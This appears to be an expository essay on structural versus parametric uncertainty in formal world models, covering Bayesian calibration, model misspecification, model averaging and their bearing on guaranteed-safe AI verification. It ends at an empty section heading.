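# Structural and parametric uncertainty in formal world models

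## What separates a model's structure from its parameters

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, including how they respond to actions. Epidemiologists use such models to project an outbreak under different policies, and engineers use them to predict how an aircraft will respond to its controls. A model's structure is the set of variables, mechanisms and equations that stay the same while the modeller fits the model to data. Its parameters are the numbers that the structure leaves unspecified and the modeller estimates from the data. Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about those numbers, given the structure. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the structures under consideration, if any, is adequate for the model's purpose.

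M stands for the structure, θ for the parameters and y for the outcome of interest. The model gives p(y | M, θ), the probability of y if the structure is M and its parameters have the values θ. An action, such as the choice of a dose, is written as another condition to the right of the bar.

### Two curves through the same data

Suppose a regulator wants to know the extra risk of disease from a low daily dose of a toxin. Experimenters usually give animals high doses, because at a low dose even a harmful substance would make too few of them ill to measure the effect. In an invented experiment on a disease that never occurs without the toxin, four groups of 50 animals receive daily doses of 40, 60, 80 and 100 units, and 6, 9, 12 and 15 animals fall ill, respectively.

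One possible structure is a straight line, on which every unit of toxin adds the same risk: risk = β × dose. Another assumes that the body clears small doses without harm, so the risk is zero up to a threshold dose τ and γ × (dose − τ) above it. The slopes β and γ and the threshold τ are parameters, while the choice between the two equations is structural.

Calibration means adjusting the parameters until the model matches the observations. The usual guide is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model at particular parameter values. The likelihood peaks at β = 0.003 for the straight line and near γ = 0.0035 for the model with a threshold at 10 units.

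| Dose | Animals ill, of 50 | Expected on the line | Expected with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| 60 | 9 | 9.00 | 8.75 |
| 80 | 12 | 12.00 | 12.25 |
| 100 | 15 | 15.00 | 15.75 |

The two sets of expected counts never differ by as much as one animal, and chance alone moves a count in a group of 50 by two or three. The observed counts are only about 1.1 times as probable on the line as with the threshold. At a dose of 1 unit, however, the line implies 3,000 extra cases among a million exposed people and the threshold implies none. (Both figures assume that people respond as the animals do, which is a structural assumption of its own.)

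A Bayesian analyst would express the remaining doubt about the slope as a probability distribution. The analyst begins with a prior, the distribution over θ before seeing the data x, and multiplies it by the likelihood. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the result is the posterior:

p(θ | x, M) ∝ p(x | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

With a nearly flat prior, the posterior for β puts about 95% of its probability between 0.0022 and 0.0038, or 2,200 to 3,800 cases per million at a dose of 1. Zero is far outside that range, although the threshold structure, which implies no cases at that dose, fits the data almost as well. Testing ten times as many animals at the same four doses, with the same proportions falling ill, would narrow the range to roughly 2,750 to 3,250 but raise the likelihood ratio between the two structures only to about 2.5. More data of the same kind would therefore make the estimate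 of the slope more precise but leave the regulator unsure whether anyone falls ill at a dose of 1.

The space shuttle Challenger's launch is a real example of the same pattern. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, reanalysed the records of the 23 earlier shuttle flights to estimate the chance of erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. No earlier flight had launched below 53°F, and the forecast for Challenger was 31°F. Draper fitted five structures in which temperature affected the seals, differing in the shape of the curve and in whether the equation included a second variable, test pressure. The five curves nearly coincided over the observed temperatures, but at 31°F the mean probability of erosion ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, depending on the structure.

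### Chance, faulty measurements and faulty code

A toxicologist who knew that the probability of illness at 40 units was exactly 0.12 still could not say how many animals in the next group would fall ill. This variation is separate from both parametric and structural uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Policy Analysis and Statistics*, Hodges (1988) used "risk" for variation that remains once the structure is in place. He also distinguished technical uncertainty, which arises when analysts carry out their calculations.

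*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) gives a fuller typology for models that support policy decisions. It classifies each uncertainty by its location in the model, its level and its nature. The locations include the context (where the modeller draws the boundary of the system), the inputs, the parameters, the model structure and the technical implementation. Implementation faults include a typing error in the program that calculates the toxin risk and a hardware bug such as the one that made an early Pentium processor produce wrong results in ordinary arithmetic. Measurement error enters through the data when the sample of animals is unrepresentative, the instrument reads consistently too high, or repeated readings scatter.

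Walker and colleagues defined the level of an uncertainty as its place on a scale from complete determinism to total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty, which probabilities describe adequately, lies towards the determinist end. Scenario uncertainty comes next, where analysts can list what might happen but cannot say how likely each outcome is. Recognised ignorance lies beyond that, where analysts know that they do not understand the mechanism. The nature of an uncertainty is either lack of knowledge, which research may reduce, or inherent variability, which research might not reduce.

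In this scheme, uncertainty about the slope and uncertainty about the threshold have the same nature, because both come from lack of knowledge, but they tend to differ in level. The slope comes with a standard error, whereas a toxicologist may be able to name the line and the threshold as candidates without a good basis for saying how probable each is. Walker and colleagues allow that structural uncertainty can be statistical too, if someone can describe the deviation from the truth in statistical terms. They also warn that anyone who analyses only statistical uncertainty assumes that the equations are reasonably good.

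### The boundary moves with the model

If τ equals zero, the threshold equation is the straight line, so an analyst who leaves τ free turns the structural question of line or threshold into the parametric question of whether τ is zero. When neither equation is a special case of the other, the analyst can add a switch variable s, with s = 0 for one equation and s = 1 for the other, and estimate it with the other parameters. A flexible function covers more structures, since it can take the form of any curve that never falls as the dose rises. The analyst could even infer the equation itself by searching over all the programs in some language that compute a risk from a dose.

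For this reason some statisticians deny that the distinction is deep. In the published discussion of Draper's paper, John Pratt wrote that structural uncertainty differs from parametric uncertainty "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle", and Draper agreed in his reply. Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick, also discussants, argued that a real difference remains. A parameter has meaning only within its structure. The slope of the line is the risk each unit of toxin adds at any dose, while the slope of the threshold model is the risk each unit adds above τ, so a distribution for "the slope" makes sense only once the equation is specified.

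Absorbing structure into parameters can also leave those parameters very uncertain. Walker and colleagues note that structural uncertainty is likely to dominate in a simple model with few parameters, while a complicated model can fit the data very well even though its parameters remain very uncertain. In the toxin example, the regulator still does not know where the threshold is after freeing τ, because the high-dose data constrain τ only weakly. The uncertainty about the equation has become a wide posterior for τ.

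Some structural choices always remain after others have been turned into parameters. Even the most flexible curve relating risk to dose leaves out the person's age, the timing of the doses and any other chemical in the water. A search over programs still needs a language and a prior over the programs in it. Draper uses a count to show why data cannot settle all of these choices. For a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations, a fully general model has 1,023 free numbers, while the common assumption that the observations are independent and share one probability leaves only one. Ten observations support only a very rough comparison among the possibilities between those extremes. Longer sequences do not help, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so some assumption has to rule out most of them beforehand.

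Michael Lavine, another of the discussants, pointed out a problem with any short list of parametric models. If more shuttle flights had taken place above 53°F, the analysis would have converged on whichever listed curve fitted best in that range. The stated uncertainty at 31°F would have shrunk towards zero, even with no launches near that temperature. In the toxin example, data from enough high-dose animals would likewise eventually distinguish the line from a threshold at 10. The regulator would then have a low-dose estimate with little stated uncertainty, but it would not account for any unlisted curve that bends below 40.

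The workable definition of structure is therefore whatever an analyst holds fixed during a particular fit. A larger model can let part of that structure vary, but it has to fix something else.

### Structure as an unknown to average over

Draper's complaint was that analysts commonly search the data for a single best structure and then calculate as if they had known it all along. Their intervals cover doubt about θ and omit doubt about M. His remedy was to treat the structure as one more unknown:

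p(y | x) = Σ p(Mᵢ | x) × p(y | x, Mᵢ)

Each structure Mᵢ gives a prediction averaged over its parameters, and the combined prediction is the sum of these, each weighted by the probability of its structure given the data. The variance of the combined prediction is the average variance within the structures plus the variance between their mean predictions. Analysts who commit to a single structure set the between-structure term to zero.

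For the toxin at a dose of 1, weighting the linear and threshold structures equally gives an expected 1,500 cases per million, and about 96% of the variance comes from the disagreement between the two structures. Neither structure supports the figure of 1,500, so a regulator would learn more from the two separate answers than from their average.

In the Challenger analysis, Draper averaged six structures, the five above and one with no temperature effect. The variance was 0.047, more than twice that of the standard logistic curve alone, and about 30% of it came from differences between structures. The 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F widened from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1. Both calculations implied that the launch was unacceptably dangerous.

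His other example, the price of oil, shows how much the result depends on what is averaged. In 1980 a working group at Stanford ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios, including a reference case. Averaging the ten models under the reference case gave a predicted 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. When Draper averaged over all twelve scenarios and added an allowance for prediction error, the standard deviation rose to about $30, and he considered $13 "by no means out of the question". Yet the first percentile of his distribution was about $14, so the actual price was still in the extreme tail, and the mean had risen to $46, further from the actual price. The wider distribution would have encouraged more hedging, but it was not a good forecast.

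Draper called computing the predictions and the weights "essentially technical" and choosing the structures "substantive". He advised looking for structures that are plausible on the data and would lead to a different answer from the favoured one. *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987) had called this practice staking out the corners of model space. He admitted that no such search protects against something totally unexpected.

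David Cox doubted that the weights were worth having. He had chaired the group behind a 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales, which presented 11 models side by side and discussed their merits in words. He thought prior probabilities for the models had "an air of bogus quantification". Draper replied that a government with a fixed budget has to balance the risk of spending too much on AIDS against the risk of spending too little, and that officials who receive no weights will rely on intuition. Cox's objection is strongest when nobody can defend the priors, as is often the case with rival mechanisms.

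### Guarantees that rest on a world model

The distinction matters in AI safety because some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe, which requires a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. If the world model contains a toxin threshold at 10 units, a verifier could correctly certify a system that exposes a million people to a dose of 1. If the straight line is the true model, 3,000 of them fall ill even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to include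 its own uncertainty, partly as probabilities and partly as Knightian uncertainty, a set of possibilities without a single probability distribution over them. They rank ways of building world models by the safety each would offer. They also note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

Before any verifier runs, someone has to decide whether such a model should include a threshold. Is scientific judgment needed mainly for decisions like this, while fitting the numbers is largely routine? And how far can combining many models replace that judgment, when people still have to choose which models to combine?

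## Mathematical results on fitting parameters within a fixed model

Fitting parameters is nearly routine once the model's structure is chosen. The steps are much the same for a heart cell as for a toxin, and software carries out most of them. Mathematicians have also proved how the fitted values behave as data accumulate, whether or not the structure is correct.

### The fitting routine

The modeller begins by writing down the likelihood. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, fitted a model of a human heart cell, a set of differential equations for the voltage across the cell's membrane. The main parameters are the strengths of the currents that carry ions in and out of the cell. With u for the experimental conditions, such as how often an electrode stimulates the cell, the i-th voltage measurement is

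yᵢ = fᵢ(θ, u) + εᵢ

Here fᵢ is the voltage that the equations give and εᵢ is the measurement error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the likelihood is

p(y | θ) ∝ exp(−Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ(θ, u))² / 2σ²)

The parameters with the highest likelihood are therefore those with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The analyst then chooses a prior for each parameter. Lei and colleagues gave every current strength a uniform prior, from a tenth of its published value to ten times that value. Finding the constant that makes the posterior total 1 requires integrating over every combination of parameter values, which is rarely feasible for more than a few parameters.

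Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the integral. The simplest version starts at some parameter setting θ, proposes a small random step to θ′ and computes

r = p(y | θ′) p(θ′) / [p(y | θ) p(θ)]

in which the unknown constant cancels. The algorithm takes the step if r is at least 1. Otherwise it takes the step with probability r and stays where it is the rest of the time. In a long run, the share of steps that fall in any region of parameter space approximates the posterior probability of that region.

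Some simulators can generate data but have no usable formula for the likelihood. An epidemic simulation that tracks individual people is one example, because too many infection histories could produce the same case counts to sum over them all. Simulation-based inference requires only running the simulator. In the simplest version, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator and keeps the draws whose output closely resembles the data. Newer methods train a neural network on many pairs of parameters and simulated outputs, then use it to approximate the posterior for the real data.

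Diagnostics test whether the computation worked. Analysts start several chains from different points and compare them, because chains that settle in different regions cannot all represent the posterior. They also estimate how many independent draws would be as informative as the chain, since successive steps resemble each other. They can also simulate data from known parameters and try to recover those parameters. Lei and colleagues did this with their heart model and obtained a narrow posterior very close to the values they had put in. The fitted model also correctly predicted the cell's response to a drug that was absent from the data.

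### Decisions that software leaves to the modeller

Packages such as PINTS, the open-source package that Lei and colleagues used, perform the optimisation and sampling, and standard software computes the convergence diagnostics. The modeller still has to describe the noise. For example, successive readings from one instrument often err in the same direction. If 10,000 such readings carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, treating them as independent makes the intervals about three times too narrow. When an instrument reports only a range, the likelihood can be taken as the probability that the measurement falls inside that range, as in Ling, Mullins and Mahadevan's *Calibration of multi-physics computational models using Bayesian networks* (2012).

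Another decision is whether the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the data could determine them. Suppose the body absorbs a fraction a of each dose of a toxin, and each absorbed unit adds a risk b. The number of animals that fall ill depends on a and b only through their product, so a = 0.5 with b = 0.006 fits exactly as well as a = 1 with b = 0.003. More data from the same experiment cannot separate them, and a narrow posterior for a would reflect the prior alone. Ling and colleagues devised a test, based on a first-order Taylor expansion of the model, that finds such parameters before anyone uses computing time to estimate them. The remedy is usually a different experiment or a better-informed prior, and both require knowledge of the subject.

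The choice of data can matter more than the amount. In the invented toxin experiment, data from 2,000 animals at the original four doses would barely favour the straight line over the threshold. Testing 1,000 animals at 20 units would separate the two clearly, with about 60 cases expected on the line and about 35 with the threshold. A toxicologist would run that experiment only after considering that there might be a threshold.

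Fitting requires judgment, but an analyst can check most of these decisions afterwards. For example, they can rerun the fit with another prior to see whether the result changes, or plot the errors in time order to see whether they are correlated.

### What holds when the structure is correct

Suppose that the data really do come from the model, at some true parameter value θ₀. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior then concentrates on θ₀ as the number of observations n grows. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem also gives its shape:

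p(θ | y) ≈ Normal(θ̂, 1 / (n × I(θ₀)))

where θ̂ is the value with the highest likelihood. The Fisher information I measures how sharply a single observation distinguishes θ₀ from nearby values. The width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is why ten times as many animals cut the range for the toxin's slope by a factor of about three.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes the theorem by its practical consequence, that 95% posterior intervals are also valid confidence intervals.

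In repeated experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain θ₀. The prior must give some weight to values near θ₀, but its exact shape stops mattering once there are enough data. Mathematicians are still relaxing the technical conditions. For example, Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved versions that replace the usual smoothness assumptions with convexity.

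All of these results depend on realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses considered. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, doubt that it ever holds in the social sciences. In their experience, a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model that social scientists now use.

### What happens when the structure is wrong

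If no parameter value reproduces the true process, the posterior has no true value to find. It usually concentrates all the same, on the pseudo-true value, the parameter value that brings the model closest to the process that generated the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true density g and a model density f(x | θ), it is

D(θ) = E[log g(X) − log f(X | θ)]

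with X drawn from g. The divergence is zero if the two densities are identical and positive otherwise.

Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument for this result. The maximum-likelihood estimate maximises the average of log f(xᵢ | θ) over the data. By the law of large numbers, that average tends to E[log f(X | θ)], which equals E[log g(X)] − D(θ). Since E[log g(X)] does not depend on θ, maximising the likelihood is equivalent in the limit to minimising D. Halbert White developed the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). The posterior also concentrates where D is smallest, because the likelihood is a product over observations. If the divergence at θ exceeds the minimum by d, the posterior density there shrinks roughly as e^(−nd) after n observations.

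For example, suppose that the truth is y = x², with x uniform on [0, 1], and that each measurement of y has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. An analyst who knows the size of the error fits the line y = θx. Minimising the divergence then means minimising the average squared gap between the line and the curve:

E[(x² − θx)²] = 1/5 − θ/2 + θ²/3

The minimum is at θ = 0.75. With 10,000 points and a nearly flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of θ is 0.1/√(10,000/3), or about 0.0017. At x = 2 the fitted line predicts a mean of about 1.5, with a 95% interval of ±0.007, but the true mean is 4. A million points would narrow the interval to ±0.0007 and leave its centre at 1.5. A slope of θ = 2 would give the correct mean at x = 2, but after 10,000 points its posterior density is about e^(−260,000) times the peak density.

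The interval is too narrow even for the pseudo-true value, 1.5. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that under misspecification the posterior still tends to a normal distribution, but its width can be wrong. If the analyst samples x at random, the slope varies between data sets partly because different samples fall on different parts of the curve, and the line's noise model omits this variation. The "sandwich" formula, which estimates the variation from the observed errors, gives ±0.011 at x = 2 instead of ±0.007. The uncorrected 95% interval would contain 1.5 in only about 78% of repeated experiments. Correcting the width fixes the coverage of 1.5 but does not shift the interval toward 4.

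The posterior need not settle on one value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that it concentrates on a set that may contain several values, without necessarily converging to any distribution over them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the analyst considers only the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, about 91% of data sets would leave the analyst more than 99% sure of one of the hypotheses, but with enough further tosses the analyst would come to favour the other, and would keep switching between them.

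More flexible models and faster algorithms do not remove the difficulty. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, where all the posterior probability still goes to the model even if the truth lies at a distance from it. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples in which concentration needs stronger assumptions than the usual one about the prior. Variational Bayes replaces sampling with a faster approximation to the posterior, and Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that this approximation centres on the same closest-fitting value.

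A wrong model can still give the right answer to a particular question. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider an analyst who estimates a mean from normal data and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 2, the posterior still centres on the true mean, but a 95% interval contains it only about 67% of the time. Gelman and Shalizi write that the effect of misspecification on the quantities of interest can range from nil to profound. An analyst cannot tell from the theorems how large the effect is in a given case.

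### Wrong structures that fit through wrong parameters

The heart model shows how easily an analyst can mistake a serious case for a harmless one. Lei and colleagues generated voltage traces from a published model of the cell, then fitted a modified version of that model to them. The two models had the same currents, but five responded to voltage differently. They fitted eight current strengths to data from five heartbeats at one per second.

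The fit was excellent, and the fitted model also predicted the voltage at two beats per second, a test that modellers in the field commonly accept as validation. Lei and colleagues then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current. The drug modestly lengthened each heartbeat's electrical signal in the model that generated the data, but in the fitted model the voltage never returned to its resting level. Lei and colleagues made 200 predictions with parameters drawn from the posterior, and the curves were visually indistinguishable.

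None of the eight estimated strengths was close to the value used to generate the data, and two had fallen to the prior's lower limit. Errors in the parameters had compensated for errors in the equations, but this worked only while the balance of currents stayed the same, and the drug changed that balance. The usual diagnostics would not have caught the problem, because the optimiser had found the best fit and the posterior was narrow.

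Noise parameters can absorb structural error too. If the analyst who fits a line to y = x² also estimates the size of the measurement error, the estimate tends to 0.15 instead of 0.1. The extra 0.05 arises because a line can't fit the curve, but in the output it looks like the effect of a less accurate instrument.

The hydrologist Keith Beven described the general problem in *On the concept of model structural error* (2005). A modeller who compares predicted and measured river flow sees only the total error, which combines errors in the rainfall data, the model's structure and the flow measurements. The usual statistical treatment treats it all as measurement error. If the rain gauges miss a tenth of the rain, for example, calibration can compensate by setting evaporation too low. The model will then match past flows but misjudge how a warmer climate affects evaporation.

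As a result, many combinations of structure and parameters fit the observations about equally well, which Beven calls equifinality. The straight line and the threshold for the toxin are a small example. Equifinality is harmless if all the combinations give matching predictions of the quantity of interest, and the modeller can check this only by building several and comparing them. Beven argued for putting more effort into evaluating and rejecting models. He also warned that even a perfect model would fail if run on poor rainfall data, so the soundness of a rejection depends on how well the modeller has assessed the data.

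### Checks that reject a model without replacing it

Statisticians can look for structural error by comparing the observed data with data that the fitted model generates. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a new data set of the same size and repeats this many times. The simulated data sets follow the distribution

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

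The analyst then picks a feature of the data, T, and finds the proportion of simulated data sets in which T is larger than in the real one. A proportion very near 0 or 1 means the fitted model would hardly ever produce data like those observed.

In the x² example, T could be the average of y for x above 0.9. The observed average would be about 0.90, while the simulated averages would cluster around 0.71 with a standard deviation of less than 0.004, so the check would clearly reject the line. If T were instead the average of x × y, the check would miss the problem however curved the true relationship was, because least squares sets the slope so that this average on the line equals the observed average.

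A passed check therefore counts in a model's favour only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. Gelman and Shalizi take this idea, called severity, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. The heart model's test at two beats per second was not severe, because the wrong model passed it easily. Lei and colleagues recommend validation data that are far from the calibration data and as close as possible to the conditions in which people will use the model, so someone who knows what the model is for has to choose the data.

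More broadly, Gelman and Shalizi claim that a check can reject a model before anyone has an alternative. They point out that physicists around 1900 knew from the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect, among other things, that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. A calculation that only compares the probabilities of listed models cannot reject all of them, since their probabilities always sum to 1.

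Some Bayesians answer that an analyst who is willing to consider other models should add them to the list. Gelman and Shalizi reply that no analyst can list every model that might be right, because there are always some the analyst has not thought of. Adding a "none of the above" entry does not solve this, because the analyst would need to know how probable that entry makes the data. Statisticians also disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too lenient, but all sides accept that a model can be found to fail even when no rival has been specified.

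Two of Gelman's own studies show what happens after a model is rejected. In the first, he and his colleagues modelled how income affected voting in the 50 American states. Their model let some states lean more Republican than others but gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that the effect was not the same everywhere. When they let it vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the expanded model also failed, and they had to allow for curves that did not steadily rise or fall.

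The other study examined the redrawing of state legislative districts. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King first assumed that redistricting shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that an existing advantage persisted much more strongly in states that had not redrawn their districts. In the replacement model, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce any existing advantage, whichever party held it. The original model could not represent that effect at any parameter value.

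In both studies the graph showed roughly where the model failed, but the researchers had to work out what to try next. Sometimes several alternatives fit the data about equally well. Fifty points from the x² example would be enough to reject the straight line, but they would hardly distinguish the parabola from the curve (e^(2x) − 1)/(e² − 1), which stays within 0.04 of it between 0 and 1. At x = 2, however, the parabola gives 4 and the exponential curve gives 8.4. A failed check does not provide a correction or a new structure, but modellers can add a discrepancy term to represent what the existing structure misses, and researchers have begun to ask AI systems to propose new structures.

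In their *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi restated their main target, the belief that Bayesian statistics is an algorithmic process that ends in the probabilities of competing models. They argued that the algorithm derives a model's consequences, and that learning often begins when those consequences turn out to be false.

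### Small errors in chaotic models

The line fitted to x² was a crude model. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even a nearly correct structure may not give nearly correct forecasts when the model is nonlinear. Small errors in the starting state can grow quickly in such models, so forecasters run the model from many slightly different states and report probabilities. Frigg and colleagues claimed that this remedy works only if the equations are exactly right.

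Their demonstration uses the logistic map, a standard equation for a population x, measured as a fraction of its maximum:

x → 4x(1 − x)

In their story, one apprentice of Laplace's all-knowing demon has the true equation for a population but does not know its exact starting size. A less experienced apprentice shares that ignorance and also uses the logistic map in place of the true equation, which is slightly different:

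x → 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.32 × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Suppose both apprentices know the starting population is within 0.0001 of 0.3. After eight steps, the true equation gives a population between about 0.32 and 0.37, while the logistic map gives one between about 0.42 and 0.48. The less experienced apprentice's range excludes every value that could occur, even though it allows for uncertainty about the starting value.

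Critics have rejected the general conclusion, which they say would undermine much of climate science if true. They dispute both the demonstration and a supporting argument from the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its trajectories. Many systems lack this property, but that means only that some small change would alter the pattern, not that a typical one would or that forecasts would go wrong within any particular time.

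The demonstration is similarly limited because it covers only one pair of equations. A small enough structural error also has little effect on the forecast over a fixed number of steps. If the difference between the two equations were ten times smaller, the true population after eight steps would be about 0.44, well inside the range from the logistic map. Errors in this map roughly double at each step on average, so making the structural error ten times smaller adds about three steps of useful forecasting.

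The critics are therefore right that the example does not discredit nonlinear models in general. It does establish the weaker claim, made by Frigg in *Probabilistic forecasting*, that treating such a model's output as probabilities for decisions "can be seriously misleading". How long a forecast remains useful depends on the size of the structural error and how fast it grows, and a forecaster who varies only the starting state and the parameters measures neither.

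## Mathematical results on averaging over several models

Bayesian model averaging, Draper's remedy for structural uncertainty, needs a probability for each structure. *Bayesian model averaging* (Fragoso and Louzada, 2015) found 587 journal articles from 1996 to 2014 that used the method, in fields from medicine to meteorology. The mathematics is short and shows fairly exactly what averaging can and cannot do about a wrong structure.

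### From data to weights

Suppose the analyst lists K structures and gives each a prior probability. Bayes' rule then applies to structures just as it does to parameters:

p(Mₖ | x) = p(x | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(x | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The quantity p(x | Mₖ) is the marginal likelihood, the probability the structure gives the data after averaging over its parameters under their prior:

p(x | Mₖ) = ∫ p(x | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

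A very flexible structure may fit the data closely at its best parameter setting, but its prior also covers many settings that fit badly. These lower its marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises flexibility that is not needed to fit the data. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two structures' marginal likelihoods, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds.

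Markov chain Monte Carlo can fit a single structure without computing this integral, but the weights depend on the integral's value, so analysts have to approximate it, usually by sampling. The work also grows with the number of structures. A regression with 20 possible explanatory variables has more than a million subsets to compare, so analysts either discard the improbable ones early or search the subsets at random.

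Write wₖ for the posterior probability of structure k, and μₖ and vₖ for the mean and variance of its prediction. The combined prediction has mean μ = Σ wₖμₖ. Its variance is the average of y² minus the square of the mean, which is Σ wₖ(vₖ + μₖ²) − μ². Rearranging gives

Var(y | x) = Σ wₖvₖ + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the within-model variance and the second is the between-model variance. When the within-model variance dominates, as *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) explains, the analyst's choice among the probable structures hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when the between-model variance dominates. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) splits the variance further, into a separate term for each choice that goes into a model. The between-model variance can also guide data collection, and *An ensemble-based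 approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) bases its sampling strategy on it.

### A structure missing from the list

Suppose that people swallow 1/300 of a unit of the toxin each day. The straight line then implies 10 extra cases per million, and the threshold at 10 units implies none. The regulator gives the two structures equal prior probabilities, and the animal data favour the line by a Bayes factor of 4. (About 3,400 animals at the original four doses would produce such a factor, if the same proportions fell ill and both slopes had the same flat prior.) The weights are 4/5 and 1/5, so the expected number of cases is

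0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 per million

and the between-model variance is

0.8 × (10 − 8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 8)² = 16

which is a standard deviation of 4. Doubt about the line's slope adds less than 0.1 to the variance. The combined distribution has two separate clusters, with a probability of 0.2 at zero and 0.8 close to 10.

Now suppose that both structures are wrong. Large doses switch on a repair mechanism in the body and small doses do not, so each unit does three times as much harm at low doses, and the true figure is 30 cases per million. At 40 units and above, this third structure gives the same risks as the line. The regulator never considered it, so its prior probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the marginal likelihood, so the structure's weight stays at zero however well it would have fitted the data. The expected number of cases remains 8 per million, more than five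 standard deviations from the true figure.

If someone had listed the repair mechanism, with equal priors for all three structures, the weights would have been 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The expected number would have risen to about 18 and the between-model standard deviation to about 11. No one could have found the omission through a posterior predictive check on the animal data, because the line fits those data well. Keeping the predictions as a set without probabilities would not help either, because a set containing only 0 and 10 also leaves out 30.

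The between-model variance measures how much predictions differ among the model structures included in the average. A large variance is a useful warning. When the variance is small, the predictions may be similar because they are correct or because they share the same error.

### How priors and lists change the weights

With enough data, the exact shape of a parameter's prior no longer matters to its posterior, but it still affects the marginal likelihood. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter with a normal prior centred on 0 with a scale of 10, and an estimate likely to fall between −1 and 1. The prior is nearly flat over that range, so raising its scale to 100 or 1,000 would barely change the estimate. But it would divide the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider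 prior places most of its weight on values that fit badly.

The regulator's result also depends on the priors. Suppose both slopes have uniform priors from 0 to 0.01. Narrowing the line's prior to the range from 0.0025 to 0.0035 raises the Bayes factor from 4 to 40 and the expected number of cases from 8 to 9.8. Narrowing the threshold model's prior instead, to the range from 0.003 to 0.004, lowers the Bayes factor to 0.4 and the expected number of cases to 2.9. Neither change noticeably affects the estimated slopes. If the line is correct, it would take about 5,000 more animals at the original doses to offset a tenfold change in the Bayes factor.

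Bayesian averaging can predict poorly even when the true structure is among the candidates. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues generated data from a regression on 15 variables and used 15 candidate models, the k-th of which included the first k variables. With large samples, nearly every method they tried put its weight on the full model, which was the true one. Bayesian averaging did not, and its predictions were much worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the parameters.

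If every structure gets an equal prior probability, the average also depends on how many entries each kind of structure has in the list. If three laboratories each submit a threshold model, with thresholds so close together that the fits are indistinguishable, the line and the three threshold models each get a prior of 1/4. The line's weight then falls from 0.8 to 4/7 and the expected number of cases from 8 to 5.7, without any new evidence about the toxin. The statistician Edward George proposed "dilution" priors, which give less weight to structures that closely resemble each other, but someone still has to decide which structures count as similar. Fragoso and Louzada also found that a number of authors neither stated their prior probabilities for the models nor cited a source for them.

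### When the truth is off the list

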